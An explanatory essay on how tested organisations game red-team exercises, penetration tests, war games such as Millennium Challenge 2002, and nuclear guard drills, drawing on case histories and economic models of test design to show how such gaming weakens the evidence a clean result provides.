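# How organisations game red-team exercises and penetration tests, and what this means for AI red-teaming

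## What red-team tests measure and how the tested party can distort them

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to act as its adversary. It attacks a plan, building, computer network or product, within agreed limits, so that the organisation learns of weaknesses before a real enemy finds them. According to CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the name comes from American military war games, which set "blue" teams against "red" ones. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and AI developers later borrowed it for attempts to make their own models produce harmful output.

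Some organisations commission these tests to find out how good their defences are, and others because a regulator, a customer or a superior officer insists. A bad result can lead to the loss of a contract, a licence or a career, and the organisation with the most to lose often helps decide what the attackers may target, when they attack and what the report includes. Gaming means using that influence to change the test, or whatever is being tested, so that the result looks better than normal operation would justify.

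### Four kinds of test

A war game usually tests a plan or a doctrine. People play the sides of a conflict and make decisions, and rules or umpires determine what happens next. NATO's wargaming handbook lists three elements: players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. Strictly defined, a war game uses no real troops, though large military exercises often combine simulated and live forces.

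The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary, defines a red-team exercise as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The exercise tests people and procedures as well as machines. The attackers may send deceptive emails, follow an employee into the building or plant a device on the network.

A penetration test is narrower. It is an authorised attempt to break into named computer systems, and the systems' owner usually buys the test. The payment-card industry's security standard requires businesses that handle card payments to run one at least once a year. The service buyers get varies a good deal. Knowles, Baron and McGarr, in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, interviewed 54 sellers, buyers and overseers of such tests, nearly all in Britain, and found that several sellers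 did not by default exploit the weaknesses they found. One firm instead wrote scenarios and judged, without breaking in, whether an attack was feasible "on the balance of probability".

In a covert inspection, someone poses as an attacker or an ordinary member of the public to see what the defenders do when they suspect nothing. For example, an inspector might carry a dummy weapon up to an airport checkpoint. In computer security, NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* defines a covert test as one run without the technical staff's knowledge but with senior management's full permission. Overt tests, which the staff know about, cost less, carry less risk and can cover more. NIST judges that covert tests give a better picture of everyday security because the administrators are not on heightened alert. A test that gives the defenders no warning at all is called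 a no-notice test.

### Who takes part and what each wants

Five parties have a stake in the result. The sponsor orders the test or pays for it. The red team attacks, and the defenders, or blue team, try to stop them. A control group runs the exercise, rules on outcomes and knows what both sides are doing. The fifth party is the reader of the report, often someone who took no part in the test, such as a regulator, customer, insurer or minister.

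Of the parties to a test, sponsors differ most in what they want. Some may want to learn how bad their problems are, while others may only want a certificate. One of the sellers interviewed by Knowles and colleagues complained of clients who were "just looking for a tick in the box" and resented any problems that turned up. IT Security Guru (2026), a trade publication, similarly warned that the aim of a penetration test can become just getting the report.

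The red team wants to get in because its job is to find flaws. It also wants the sponsor to hire it again or, inside a large bureaucracy, to keep tolerating it. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best". The Board listed capture by the bureaucracy among the typical causes of failure, and added that a red team can bring this on itself by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants. This can happen without anyone giving an improper order.

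NIST's glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes the control group, which it calls the white team, as a neutral referee, but in a commercial exercise the group may be three or four employees of the organisation under attack. Lang's *Red Team Engagement Guide* (2019), written for the security firm TrustedSec, suggests a small circle that includes the main contact for the exercise, the head of information security and the manager of the security operations centre, which watches for intrusions. The group has to prevent accidents, such as defenders shutting down a critical system in response to a fake attack, while the exercise records the performance of its members' own colleagues.

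Defenders have the most obvious interest in the result, because a failed test means their work failed. Lang sensibly asks both sides to give up any wish to "win", and in doing so acknowledges that people do want to win.

The reader of a red-team report wants to know how the organisation would do against a real attacker on an ordinary day. Gaming becomes a problem when one party controls the test and another relies on the result. If the same person sponsors the test and reads the report, such as a chief executive who privately wants the truth, that person has little reason to game it, though subordinates may still have their own reasons.

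### What a result can support

Validity is the extent to which a test result supports a conclusion about performance outside the test. It depends on both the result and the conclusion, so a result that is good evidence for a modest claim can be almost no evidence for a much stronger one.

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A test may also be used to show that an organisation is secure, but that is a claim about all the attacks nobody tried. CSET notes that red-teaming an AI model can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and the same is true of testing physical or network security. Testers have a limited budget and a deadline, while malicious attackers, as NIST observes, can take as long as they need. Covert testers also normally use the most rudimentary weaknesses they can find, and once they are in, they have little reason to look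 for others, so even a successful test leaves most of the organisation's defences unexamined.

A claim that a system is secure also has to specify the attacker. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a guide for officials who have to deliver secure systems, puts the question as "Secure from whom?" A warehouse that keeps out burglars may fall to a trained assault team in minutes, so a clean result (a test report with no serious failure) against mock burglars doesn't show whether the warehouse could withstand the assault team.

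A clean result shows that an organisation is secure only if several assumptions hold, and the tested party can influence all of them. The part that was attacked has to resemble the rest of the organisation. The testers have to be about as capable and as free to act as the attackers the reader fears, and the day of the test has to be typical.

Tests can also mislead when nobody cheats, and an incompetent test can leave the same paperwork as a gamed one. *Wargame Pathologies* (CNA, 2004) catalogues ways in which professional war games fail. It came out of long discussions between CNA, a research organisation that serves the US Navy, and the Naval War College. Rubel, who contributed to it, later wrote in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that games can yield valid knowledge but also "valid-looking garbage". Rubel thought such garbage survives partly because people have little incentive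 to criticise a game in which they have invested heavily.

### Gaming before the test

The scope, which lists what testers may and may not attack, is probably the easiest part of a test to distort, because the parties negotiate it in private. British public bodies that want to join the government's shared network need a penetration test under a scheme called CHECK. Several buyers of CHECK tests told Knowles and colleagues that their peers deliberately narrowed the scope to reduce the risk of findings, which lead to penalties under the scheme. Two testing firms had heard the same. No one admitted to doing this themselves, and one client insisted that it preferred a wide scope. But the buyers face the same penalties as their peers, so they are in a fair position to know why someone would be tempted to narrow the scope.

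Restricting the hours of a test can make an organisation look either more or less secure. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide that experienced penetration testers wrote for their trade, says that some customers require all testing outside business hours. Testing at night avoids an outage during the working day, but it also means that no receptionist is there to hold a door open and no clerk is there to click on a bad link. Fewer defenders may be at work too, which would help the testers.

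Owners can also remove weak systems from a test by switching off an old server or locking a troublesome gate for the week. To avoid damaging the business, PTES has testers ask administrators which systems are fragile, meaning old, unpatched or prone to crash. An administrator who wants a clean result can use the answer to decide what to leave out.

The tested party can also change which people are tested. A site can put its best guards on the shift that will face the attack. In social engineering tests, where the testers try to deceive staff, the firms that Knowles and colleagues interviewed proposed targets and attack scenarios for the client to approve, and in several cases the client sent back different targets. For example, a firm might propose a senior executive and the client might choose someone more junior. The client may have a good reason, such as protecting the executive's privacy,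 but the test no longer covers the person an attacker would have chosen.

Defenders may also receive advance information about a test, as guards did before a 2003 drill at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. When a no-notice test is tipped off, readers are misled more than they would be by an open announcement, because the report still describes the test as "no notice" and they credit the defenders with an alertness that they may lack on other days.

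### Gaming during the test

Rules of engagement are the agreed limits on how testers may attack the targets in scope, covering methods, hours and effects. The control group interprets these rules during the exercise, so it can change a rule midway or overrule an outcome. Controllers overruled an outcome in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 when they brought back ships that the red team had sunk.

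Overruling a result that would end an exercise in its first hour is sometimes sensible, because the participants would get little training and may have been expensive to assemble. Penetration testers face the same problem when a client does not want them to exploit a flaw on a live system. Some clients then give the tester a login and let the test continue as if the attack had worked. The flaw stays on record, whereas in a gamed exercise it is removed.

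Defenders who discover that a test is under way can distort it on their own initiative. Lang advises security teams in that position to leave the controls as they are and watch. He writes that turning everything "up to 11" only wastes the money spent on the exercise. The results will also describe defences that nobody will keep at that level after the test.

Whether it is fair to block the testers' traffic depends on what the test is for. If the test measures how the security team reacts, blocking is part of what is being measured, and PTES describes it as perfectly acceptable. If the testers are working with that team to survey a large number of systems, blocking only hides the systems from the survey.

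### Gaming after the test

Once the red team has finished, the test results are set, but whoever writes the report can still soften a finding, move it to a lower category or leave it out.

Tested organisations can distort results by influencing severity ratings. Many testing firms in the interviews preferred their own scales to the public formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, because the version then in use did not account for chains, in which several middling flaws add up to a serious one. With these separate scales, clients found that they could not compare different firms' scores or track their own performance over the years. Where a rating rests on judgement, a client who disputes a draft may get "high" changed to "medium", and the final version need not record the dispute.

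Organisations can also keep findings vague or out of the written report. Computerworld described a security practitioner's use of a "dual report", in which a vague reference to a problem would give the penetration tester cover. She also complained, reasonably, about long lists of minor defects that cost more to repair than they are worth, and wanted to hear only about significant ones that were new to her. PTES tells testers to ask which matters they may put in writing and which they should convey only by word of mouth, and remarks that some organisations have very good reasons for the distinction. They may well have, but a finding that is only spoken will never reach a regulator.

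### When a limit is legitimate

Every test has limits, so a limit alone doesn't prove that the tested organisation is distorting the results. PTES gives several limits that any honest tester would respect. A client cannot authorise an attack on a machine it doesn't own, such as a cloud provider's server that also holds other customers' data. Privacy law may forbid testers to open medical records even after gaining access to them. Testers should try to crash a service with a flood of traffic only on an identical copy of the system, not on the one customers are using.

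A restriction on a test is legitimate, rather than gaming, if the report discloses it, it serves a purpose other than passing, and the conclusion is narrowed to account for it.

Suppose a hospital excludes its intensive-care monitors from a penetration test to protect patients. The report mentions the exclusion and concludes that the office network withstood two weeks of attack. This restriction is legitimate. But if the hospital then announces that "our systems passed an independent security test", it is gaming the exercise, even though nobody interfered with the test, because the announcement implies that the monitors were tested too.

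Purpose is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, since safety or cost can be given as a reason for nearly any exclusion. It helps to ask whether the sponsor would still want the limit if nobody else would ever see the result. The sponsor would still want to protect the patients, but would no longer have a reason to hide an embarrassing server. Disclosure and the wording of the conclusion are easier to check because both are on paper. An undisclosed limit fails whatever its motive, because readers can't allow for a limit they don't know about.

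Preparing for a test is legitimate if the improvements remain after it ends. NIST notes that a team of reviewers often goes over a network before a red team arrives, to make it as secure as possible. There is nothing underhand in this, since testing is meant to lead to lasting repairs. But extra guards who leave once the test is over distort the result, because they make the site look more secure than it usually is.

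### What gaming does to the evidence: an invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a reader loses when organisations game a test. In the example, half of 200 organisations are secure, meaning they can withstand the attackers the reader has in mind. A secure organisation gets a clean result 90% of the time. An insecure one gets a clean result 20% of the time, by luck or because the testers missed something. Half of the insecure organisations then game the test, which raises their pass rate to 90%.

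| | Clean result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 secure organisations | 90 | 10 |
| 100 insecure organisations, none gaming | 20 | 80 |
| 100 insecure organisations, half gaming | 55 | 45 |

Without gaming, 110 organisations get a clean result, and 90 of them are secure. A reader who was 50% confident that an organisation was secure can therefore be 82% confident after seeing a clean result. With gaming, 10 of the 50 honest insecure organisations and 45 of the 50 that game the test also get clean results. Secure organisations then account for 90 of 145 clean results, so the reader's confidence after seeing one is 62%, not far above the initial 50%.

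Gaming weakens a failure as evidence much less than it weakens a clean result. Without gaming, 80 of the 90 organisations that fail are insecure, or 89%. With gaming, 45 of the 55 that fail are insecure, or 82%. A failure with gaming is as strong evidence of insecurity as a clean result without gaming is of security.

This is because gaming turns failures into passes, and hardly anyone tries to do the reverse. Gaming therefore moves insecure organisations from the group that fails to the group that passes. Of the 45 insecure organisations that still fail, 40 never gamed the test and five gamed it but were caught anyway.

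A failed test also produces evidence that a third party can check without trusting the sponsor. If every insecure organisation gamed the test, 90% of both secure and insecure organisations would pass, and nobody could tell from the result alone which were secure. But a failure report would still contain a route into the network that someone else could follow, or a photograph of the dummy bomb past the checkpoint. A pass leaves little for a third party to verify, because the attack did not succeed.

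Failed tests can also mislead. A tester paid to find flaws has some reason to exaggerate them, and a security department that wants a bigger budget might welcome a bad report. The Defense Science Board also noted that some red teams have more latitude than a real adversary would. A break-in by such a team proves a weakness under the conditions of the test, and the reader has to ask who else could create those conditions.

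### Why a stricter test may not help

The example held the share of cheats at one half. In practice it will depend on what a pass is worth and what cheating costs, and economists have built models of both. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer or regulator who watches someone of unknown quality and chooses how hard to test. The good type always makes an effort, while the bad type can shirk or imitate the good type at a cost. The employer learns something from the test only while the bad type shirks. But a more powerful test for good behaviour raises the reward for imitation, and a more powerful test for bad behaviour raises the penalty for shirking. Beyond a certain strength, the bad type imitates and the employer can't tell the two apart. The need to deter imitation therefore limits how informative the test can be. The complaint about CHECK fits this pattern,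 since buyers blamed the narrow scopes on the scheme's penalties.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask how best to design a test when the tested party can secretly falsify what goes into it. Their main example is a car with software that cuts emissions only under laboratory conditions. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that falsification may win better grades but makes those grades mean less. In the 2022 model, the tested party gains 1 from approval and loses more by falsifying the further the false reading lies from the truth. If the loss from falsifying is large, the solution is to set the pass mark above the standard that matters, at the point where a candidate exactly on that standard would lose the full value of approval by falsifying enough to reach the mark. Candidates below the standard then don't falsify, because they would lose more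 than they gained. Candidates between the standard and the mark inflate their readings and pass, so the test approves the right candidates even though some of them cheat.

This stops working as falsification gets easier. At first, the tester has to approve some bad candidates so that they don't fake a passing result. As falsification gets easier still, the tester also has to reject some good ones. If falsification takes no effort, the test is useful only if the tester has a way to detect it. Removing a server from a test's scope takes almost no effort, and neither does phoning the guardroom.

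## Military war games from Midway to Millennium Challenge 2002

The control group in a war game can overrule an outcome afterwards, or it can script the game by choosing the outcome first and telling each side to make the moves that lead to it. Overruling is easier to detect because the players have seen the original result. A scripted game may contain no reversal, and someone who reads only the final report will learn that the stronger side won, as expected.

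### The Japanese game before Midway

In May 1942 the Japanese navy gamed its plan to seize Midway Atoll and destroy the American carriers that came to defend it. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) describes the incident that made the game notorious. The officer playing the Americans sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, thought this ludicrous and cut the hits to three. The *Akagi* survived, and the *Kaga* was back in service for a later game. A month later, American aircraft sank both ships and the other two carriers in the force in the real battle.

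Accounts differ on what the umpires did. A U.S. Naval Institute commentary from 2002 blames umpires who cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* reports that the officer playing the Americans did what Admiral Nimitz later did in the battle, and that the umpire ruled his actions "impossible" and then reversed the Japanese losses. That would be a much worse fault than lowering a dice roll, because it would have removed from the game the ambush that the plan needed to survive.

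The dice roll was a poor prediction of the battle. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a sceptical blog post, quotes the war-gaming writer Matthew Caffrey, who points out that the attackers in the game were B-17s, heavy bombers that rarely hit moving ships. This supports Ugaki on the number of hits, and in the battle the bombers from Midway hit no carriers. Dive-bombers from the American carriers did the damage. But by arguing about the number of hits, Ugaki overlooked the more useful question of what the fleet would do if enemy aircraft, wherever they came from, caught its carriers.

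The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, whom the Naval War College Museum quotes, call the whole event "four days of scripted silliness". In their view, Ugaki's reversal matters less than the staff's attitude. The officers treated the game as a formality, and losing another carrier in the game would probably not have changed a plan they had already settled on.

### Eligible Receiver 97

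The Pentagon handled a bad result very differently in Eligible Receiver 97, a no-notice exercise held in June 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) pieced together the exercise's three phases from declassified documents. The team first showed that it could compromise civilian infrastructure, including the power grids and emergency telephone lines of American cities. It then broke into military networks with ordinary commercial equipment and tools from the internet. In the third phase, role-players hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included hostages at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii.

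The intrusions seriously degraded military command and control. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said the defenders were on the run by the third day and the team had used only about 30% of what it had. A Marine general who observed the exercise noted that staff found it hard to tell a crime from an enemy attack, so they could not easily decide whether the military or the police should respond.

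Nobody reversed the result, and in December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, which evolved over the next decade or so into US Cyber Command. A real intrusion a few months after the exercise, known as Solar Sunrise, exposed the same weaknesses and also contributed to the change. The exercise's result was unusually hard to explain away because the NSA team had entered the department's actual networks, so nobody could blame a faulty simulation, and because the exercise was not supposed to prove the worth of a new way of fighting. The department was slower to publicise the embarrassing result than to act on it. The red team's leader, Michael Sare, was still campaigning for full declassification more than 20 years later.

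### Unified Vision 2001

The US Joint Forces Command, by contrast, had concepts to promote. Its job was to develop new ways for the army, navy, air force and marines to fight together, and its leading idea was "rapid decisive operations", which two other concepts supported. Effects-based operations meant choosing actions, including diplomatic and economic ones, for their effect on an enemy's will and behaviour as well as for the damage they did. Operational net assessment was a process, supported by a database, that was meant to map how an enemy's political, economic and military systems fitted together and predict the effects of striking any part of them.

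The command tried out these ideas in May 2001 in a war game called Unified Vision. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the red team as a landlocked regional power. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, reports that the control group told Van Riper at a crucial point that American forces had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. The blue commander had never known where the missiles were, but the controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find them.

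Any game set in the future must make assumptions about future sensors, so its result is not evidence that the sensors will work, or that a concept would succeed without them. Yet the command told Congress that the game had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper complained that this was untrue, and was promised that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise".

### How Millennium Challenge was set up

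Congress had ordered the next year's event, Millennium Challenge 2002, which ran from 24 July to 15 August. It cost $250 million and took two years to prepare. About 13,500 people took part at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live troops, and 42 linked computer models determined what happened to the simulated forces. In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, Myers (2002), then an analyst at the command, gave the central hypothesis: if an improved joint headquarters had an operational net assessment and used effects-based operations, the American forces of 2007 would be able to conduct rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy".

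Van Riper played the determined enemy, the rogue general of a Gulf state that resembled Iran or Iraq. He commanded a red team of 90 against a blue team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Gary Luck, a retired army general, led the control group. Shortly before the start, General William Kernan, head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters that the exercise was free play and that the red team had "the ability to win here".

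Three days before the exercise ended, Van Riper completed a 21-page classified report on how the organisers had limited his team. The journalist Nate Jones requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024 (National Security Archive, 2024). In the report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) rated how far each limit would interfere with judging the concepts being tested. He had no access to Blue's information during play, so his account of Blue's conduct is less reliable than his account of the orders he received. For example, he complained that Blue had hardly tried propaganda, but added that controllers later told him there had been plenty of it and that for some reason it never reached his team.

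Several limits were in place before the first day. Blue could use weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to have by 2007, including an airborne laser. It fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the 50 that would have existed if the first batch, due in 2008, had arrived a year early. During the 17 days before play began, the control group let Blue's ships sail into the Gulf unopposed and refused Red's requests to lay mines and fire on them from merchant ships. It also barred Red from starting any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., which it declared "non-experimental" hours, saying it lacked the staff to run the models around the clock.

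### The opening strike

On 25 July Blue gave Red eight demands to meet by 10 a.m. on 27 July. According to Zenko, the last was surrender. President Bush's administration had recently announced that it would strike threatening states pre-emptively, so Van Riper decided to strike before Blue did. On 26 July he rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. Red sent its sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights from the control towers, which left American eavesdroppers little to intercept.

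The next morning a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf, and Red attacked. It fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The missiles overwhelmed Blue's Aegis system, which uses radar to track and intercept them. "The whole thing was over in five, maybe ten minutes," Van Riper told Zenko.

Published counts of the losses differ. Zenko reports 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Jones also reports 19 in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, while OODA Loop's *preparing to fail* says all 16 ships in the fleet were lost. The control group recorded only four ships destroyed, and Van Riper says none of them was a major warship or an amphibious ship. Jones writes that the organisers refloated all but four ships, which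 matches the control group's count.

Van Riper's report compares, ship by ship, the control group's record of damage with an estimate by a retired naval officer who had 30 years' experience in surface ships and had commanded a group that taught sailors damage control. The officer worked out what the modelled hits would have done to each vessel. He judged several ships destroyed or out of action that the control group listed as fully operational. Staff then discovered that the linked models had left Blue's ships unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer removed every hit by such a missile and repeated his assessment, but this saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

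Van Riper wrote that the control group had "re-engineered" its figure of four losses from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on. That figure therefore reflected the organisers' schedule, and only the modelled result depended on what the players had done. He found similar gaps between modelled and recorded losses in the air and on land for the rest of the exercise.

### From overruling to scripting

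The night rules changed on 28 July. Red's troops could now move and defend themselves after dark but could not start major combat, and its ships had to stay where they were. Another message, sent at 3.40 the next morning, let both sides move and included the rule that on land "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may". Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night. The planners may have intended that, but the rule Van Riper reproduced plainly favoured Blue.

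Later on 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Live paratroopers and marines were about to land, and Blue had not yet weakened Red enough to make that possible. The controllers therefore rearranged Red's forces. A message that afternoon listed the air-defence batteries by type. Some were "already dead". Others were to "illuminate", meaning switch on their radars so that Blue could find and strike them. If that failed to clear the way, the controllers would turn off the survivors overnight. The message's writer worried that exposing Red's coastal missiles as well might be "overkill". According to a second message that evening, staff were "aligning numbers on the objectives" to get the right ratio of forces.

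According to Zenko, the control group also forbade Red to fire on the C-130 transport planes or on the V-22, an aircraft whose large tilting rotors even a crude radar could detect. Van Riper had prepared his defences to exploit this weakness. He complained to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told his team to obey the chief of staff, gave up his command and spent the remaining 17 days as an adviser.

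On the same day, 29 July, he had announced that he would use the nerve agent sarin if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying that this did not fit the personality written for the red commander. Red's chief of staff asked again on 1 August. This time the objection was that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. On 3 August Blue's senior adviser took control of where Red's chemical weapons were.

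By 5 August Blue was planning to assault four disputed islands but found that it could not assemble enough force. The control group had Red script a surrender on two of them. Van Riper offered three possible explanations: the designers had made Red too strong from the start, Blue's operational net assessment had failed to show where to strike, or the models had wrongly left Red with troops that earlier fighting should have destroyed.

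Blue was also hunting the red commander. The red team put his location into the simulation from 1 August, but Blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August a script set his location each day, and a special operations raid killed him on 9 August, as scheduled.

An earlier plan for a raid on a terrorist group shows how scripting can manufacture evidence for a concept. At a review on 1 August, Bell cited the plan as an example of what operational net assessment could do. Van Riper wrote that the intelligence had come directly from special forces staff inside the control group. Someone later worked backwards from the plan to connect it to the assessment's database.

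### The case for the organisers

Kernan answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, together with Major General Dean Cash, who had directed the experiment. Their defence, in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), begins with the exercise's schedule. Kernan had the C-17 transport aircraft for 36 hours. If Red had spread a lingering chemical over the landing zone, a real commander would have waited for the weather to clear it or landed somewhere else. Kernan could do neither, because the aircraft were needed for real operations and the United States has only so many training areas. Van Riper, he said, "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", an advantage no real enemy would have had.

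The live troops were also there to train. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the organisers could kill him on the first day and leave him idle for 13 more, or "put me back to life" and get 13 more days of experiment. Van Riper didn't really dispute this. He had played in many joint war games and, as OODA Loop reports, expected the organisers to reset the game after the sinking.

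Kernan also argued that faults in the simulation had contributed to the sinking. The live amphibious ships had to keep to narrow lanes close to the coast to avoid commercial shipping. The software moved their simulated counterparts to match, so the fleet suddenly appeared just offshore instead of over the horizon, and Red attacked at about that time. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because they had started to fire on civilian aircraft and shipping. Cash acknowledged these faults too, but he thought the blue staff should still have anticipated the attack.

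Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post by a naval enthusiast, is harsher on Van Riper and says he exploited the artificial conditions to win. It repeats an analyst's claim that he made up forces he did not have and put missiles on boats too small to carry them. But the blogger admits they could not work out which of three versions of the sinking is true, so the claim of outright cheating deserves little weight.

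This is a good defence of refloating the fleet, and a good reason to doubt that speedboats and cruise missiles would have sunk a real carrier group so easily. Van Riper's recalculation corrected for the missing defence against air-launched missiles, but not for the fleet's position near the shore or the defences that the staff had switched off altogether. If the sinking was an artefact, the honest course was to discard the engagement and explain why. Recording four losses instead of the modelled total made it look as though the fleet had fought and mostly survived.

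The fixed landing date also explains the orders of 29 July better than it explains what followed. It gave the organisers a reason to open a corridor through Red's defences, but not much of a reason to script the surrender of two islands because Blue could not muster enough troops, or to hand the enemy commander to a raiding party. As for the claim that Van Riper acted out of character, the organisers gave three different reasons for refusing to let him use chemical weapons: the commander's personality, the classification of the exercise and, in September, the 36 hours. All three may have been sincere, but Van Riper wrote that the personality he had received from staff in Cash's own directorate clearly included a readiness to use chemical weapons if ground forces attacked the mainland.

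Kernan told reporters that he regretted using the words "free play" but insisted that "we did not preconceive anything". U.S. Joint Forces Command's 752-page *millenium challenge 2002 final report*, which stayed out of public view for ten years, contradicts him. In a passage quoted by Zenko, the command conceded that it had restricted the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". It also admitted that the early rule changes may have favoured Blue. Yet the report's opening summary describes the event as the command's "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far.

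### Which conclusions survived

Van Riper did not treat every interference as fatal. The table gives a selection of his ratings.

| Limit on the red team | Effect on judging the concepts, according to Van Riper |
|---|---|
| Repeated changes to the night rules | Minimal |
| Allies added to Blue's side after the start | Minor |
| No attacks on Blue's forces as they deployed | Moderate |
| Scripted surrender of two islands | Moderate |
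| No significant attacks by Red at night | Significant |
| No chemical weapons | Significant |
| Red commander bypassed from 29 July | Very significant |
| Red commander's location and death scripted | Very significant |

The low ratings make the high ones more believable. They also suggest that the most visible irregularities were not necessarily the most damaging. Van Riper thought, for example, that three sets of night rules in three days had only distracted his staff for a while. He objected far more to the loss of a thinking enemy, because the hypothesis was about beating one. He concluded that scripting had determined the result from 31 July at the latest, and that the command could credibly present Millennium Challenge only as a training exercise that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures.

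By that standard, the exercise does not support the claim that American forces could soon win rapidly and decisively. Myers nevertheless wrote that most participants judged it a success in determining whether such operations would be possible within the decade. Even in the scripted version, Blue took 23 days, by Van Riper's count, to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland at the end.

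Others drew conclusions from parts of the event without mentioning how the controllers had set those parts up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes the air component's commander, William Hobbins, as saying that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. The controllers had ordered Red's batteries to reveal themselves and let themselves be hit, so their destruction in this game is hardly evidence that the aircraft can do this, though they may well be able to. Van Riper also warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success at shooting down ballistic missiles, because so many of its interceptors could not have existed.

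Findings about how headquarters worked are more reliable, because they depended less on who won or how the enemy was scripted. The army corps that was due to command Blue's forces left for Afghanistan in June, and its replacement had less than two weeks to prepare. Kernan credited a standing team of 55 specialists with getting the new headquarters ready in days, when such work had previously taken weeks or months. A commander travelling by aircraft also stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and officers, apart from a break of about 15 minutes when he transferred to a ship.

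The evidence of failures is also credible. Cash said of operational net assessment, which was supposed to let the staff see everything, that "obviously, it failed". He could see both sides' plans and had watched the blue staff miss the coming attack, although their commander sensed it. Misplaced ships cannot explain why the staff missed it, because there were signs before the strike. An intelligence summary dated 15 July, which Van Riper quoted, had noted groups of Red aircraft operating over water and judged this consistent with training for a simultaneous air and missile strike on a high-value American target. By September Kernan was no longer presenting all the main concepts as proven. He said that only two of the four were ready to go forward and that effects-based operations "ain't ready yet".

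Some of the bad news therefore got through, but not an account of how the command had obtained its favourable results. This mattered because senior officials wanted to use the results. Jones reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, asked Kernan afterwards what the exercise had taught that "we ought to apply to Iraq", which American forces invaded the following March. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to the command's leaders and never heard back. The public learned of his complaints in August 2002 only because someone leaked an e-mail he had sent to colleagues. He had written it partly because he feared that another press release, like the one after Unified Vision, would use his name to endorse a concept he thought had failed.

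Zenko judges the exercise as a whole less harshly than Van Riper does. He thinks Congress had demanded too much of a single event, and points out that Van Riper arrived hostile to the concepts and set out to discredit them. He also considers the experiment highly useful, largely because of its effect on those who took part. Bell, the losing commander, said that Red had "sunk my damn navy" and that everyone had learned from it. He set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. The attack of 27 July persuaded him to do so, and it took place before the controllers started writing the enemy's moves.

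## Nuclear guard drills and airport screening tests: defenders warned in advance

Defenders who learn the attack plan beforehand leave much less evidence than the controllers of Millennium Challenge, who had to send messages to change the exercise's course, which Van Riper could quote afterwards. Forewarned defenders can win without a referee overruling anything, and the record of the drill will show only that they were in the right place when the attack came.

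### The Y-12 drill of June 2003

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its armed guards practise against mock attackers. In 2003 a live drill cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site first simulated attacks on a computer and then staged some of them with real people to check the simulated results.

On 26 June 2003 the site staged four attacks. The guards won all four, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager, a federal official, began to suspect that someone had compromised the test. His staff heard that guards had seen the simulations and got conflicting accounts of who had allowed it, so he called in the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog.

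The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirms his suspicion. The day before the drill, two guards due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks. Both denied that this had affected what they did or the directions they gave others. The inspectors then watched the simulations and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was starting. The order of the targets was supposed to be secret, but a guard who could recognise each attack from its opening didn't need to know it. Other guards told the inspectors that word of the order spread through the lower ranks after the first attack.

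Guards at Y-12 had taken part in computer simulations for several years. The manager didn't mind that, but he saw a "problem" with showing them the drill's own scenarios the day before. A Sandia National Laboratories expert on the simulation software agreed that this gave away too much. The inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

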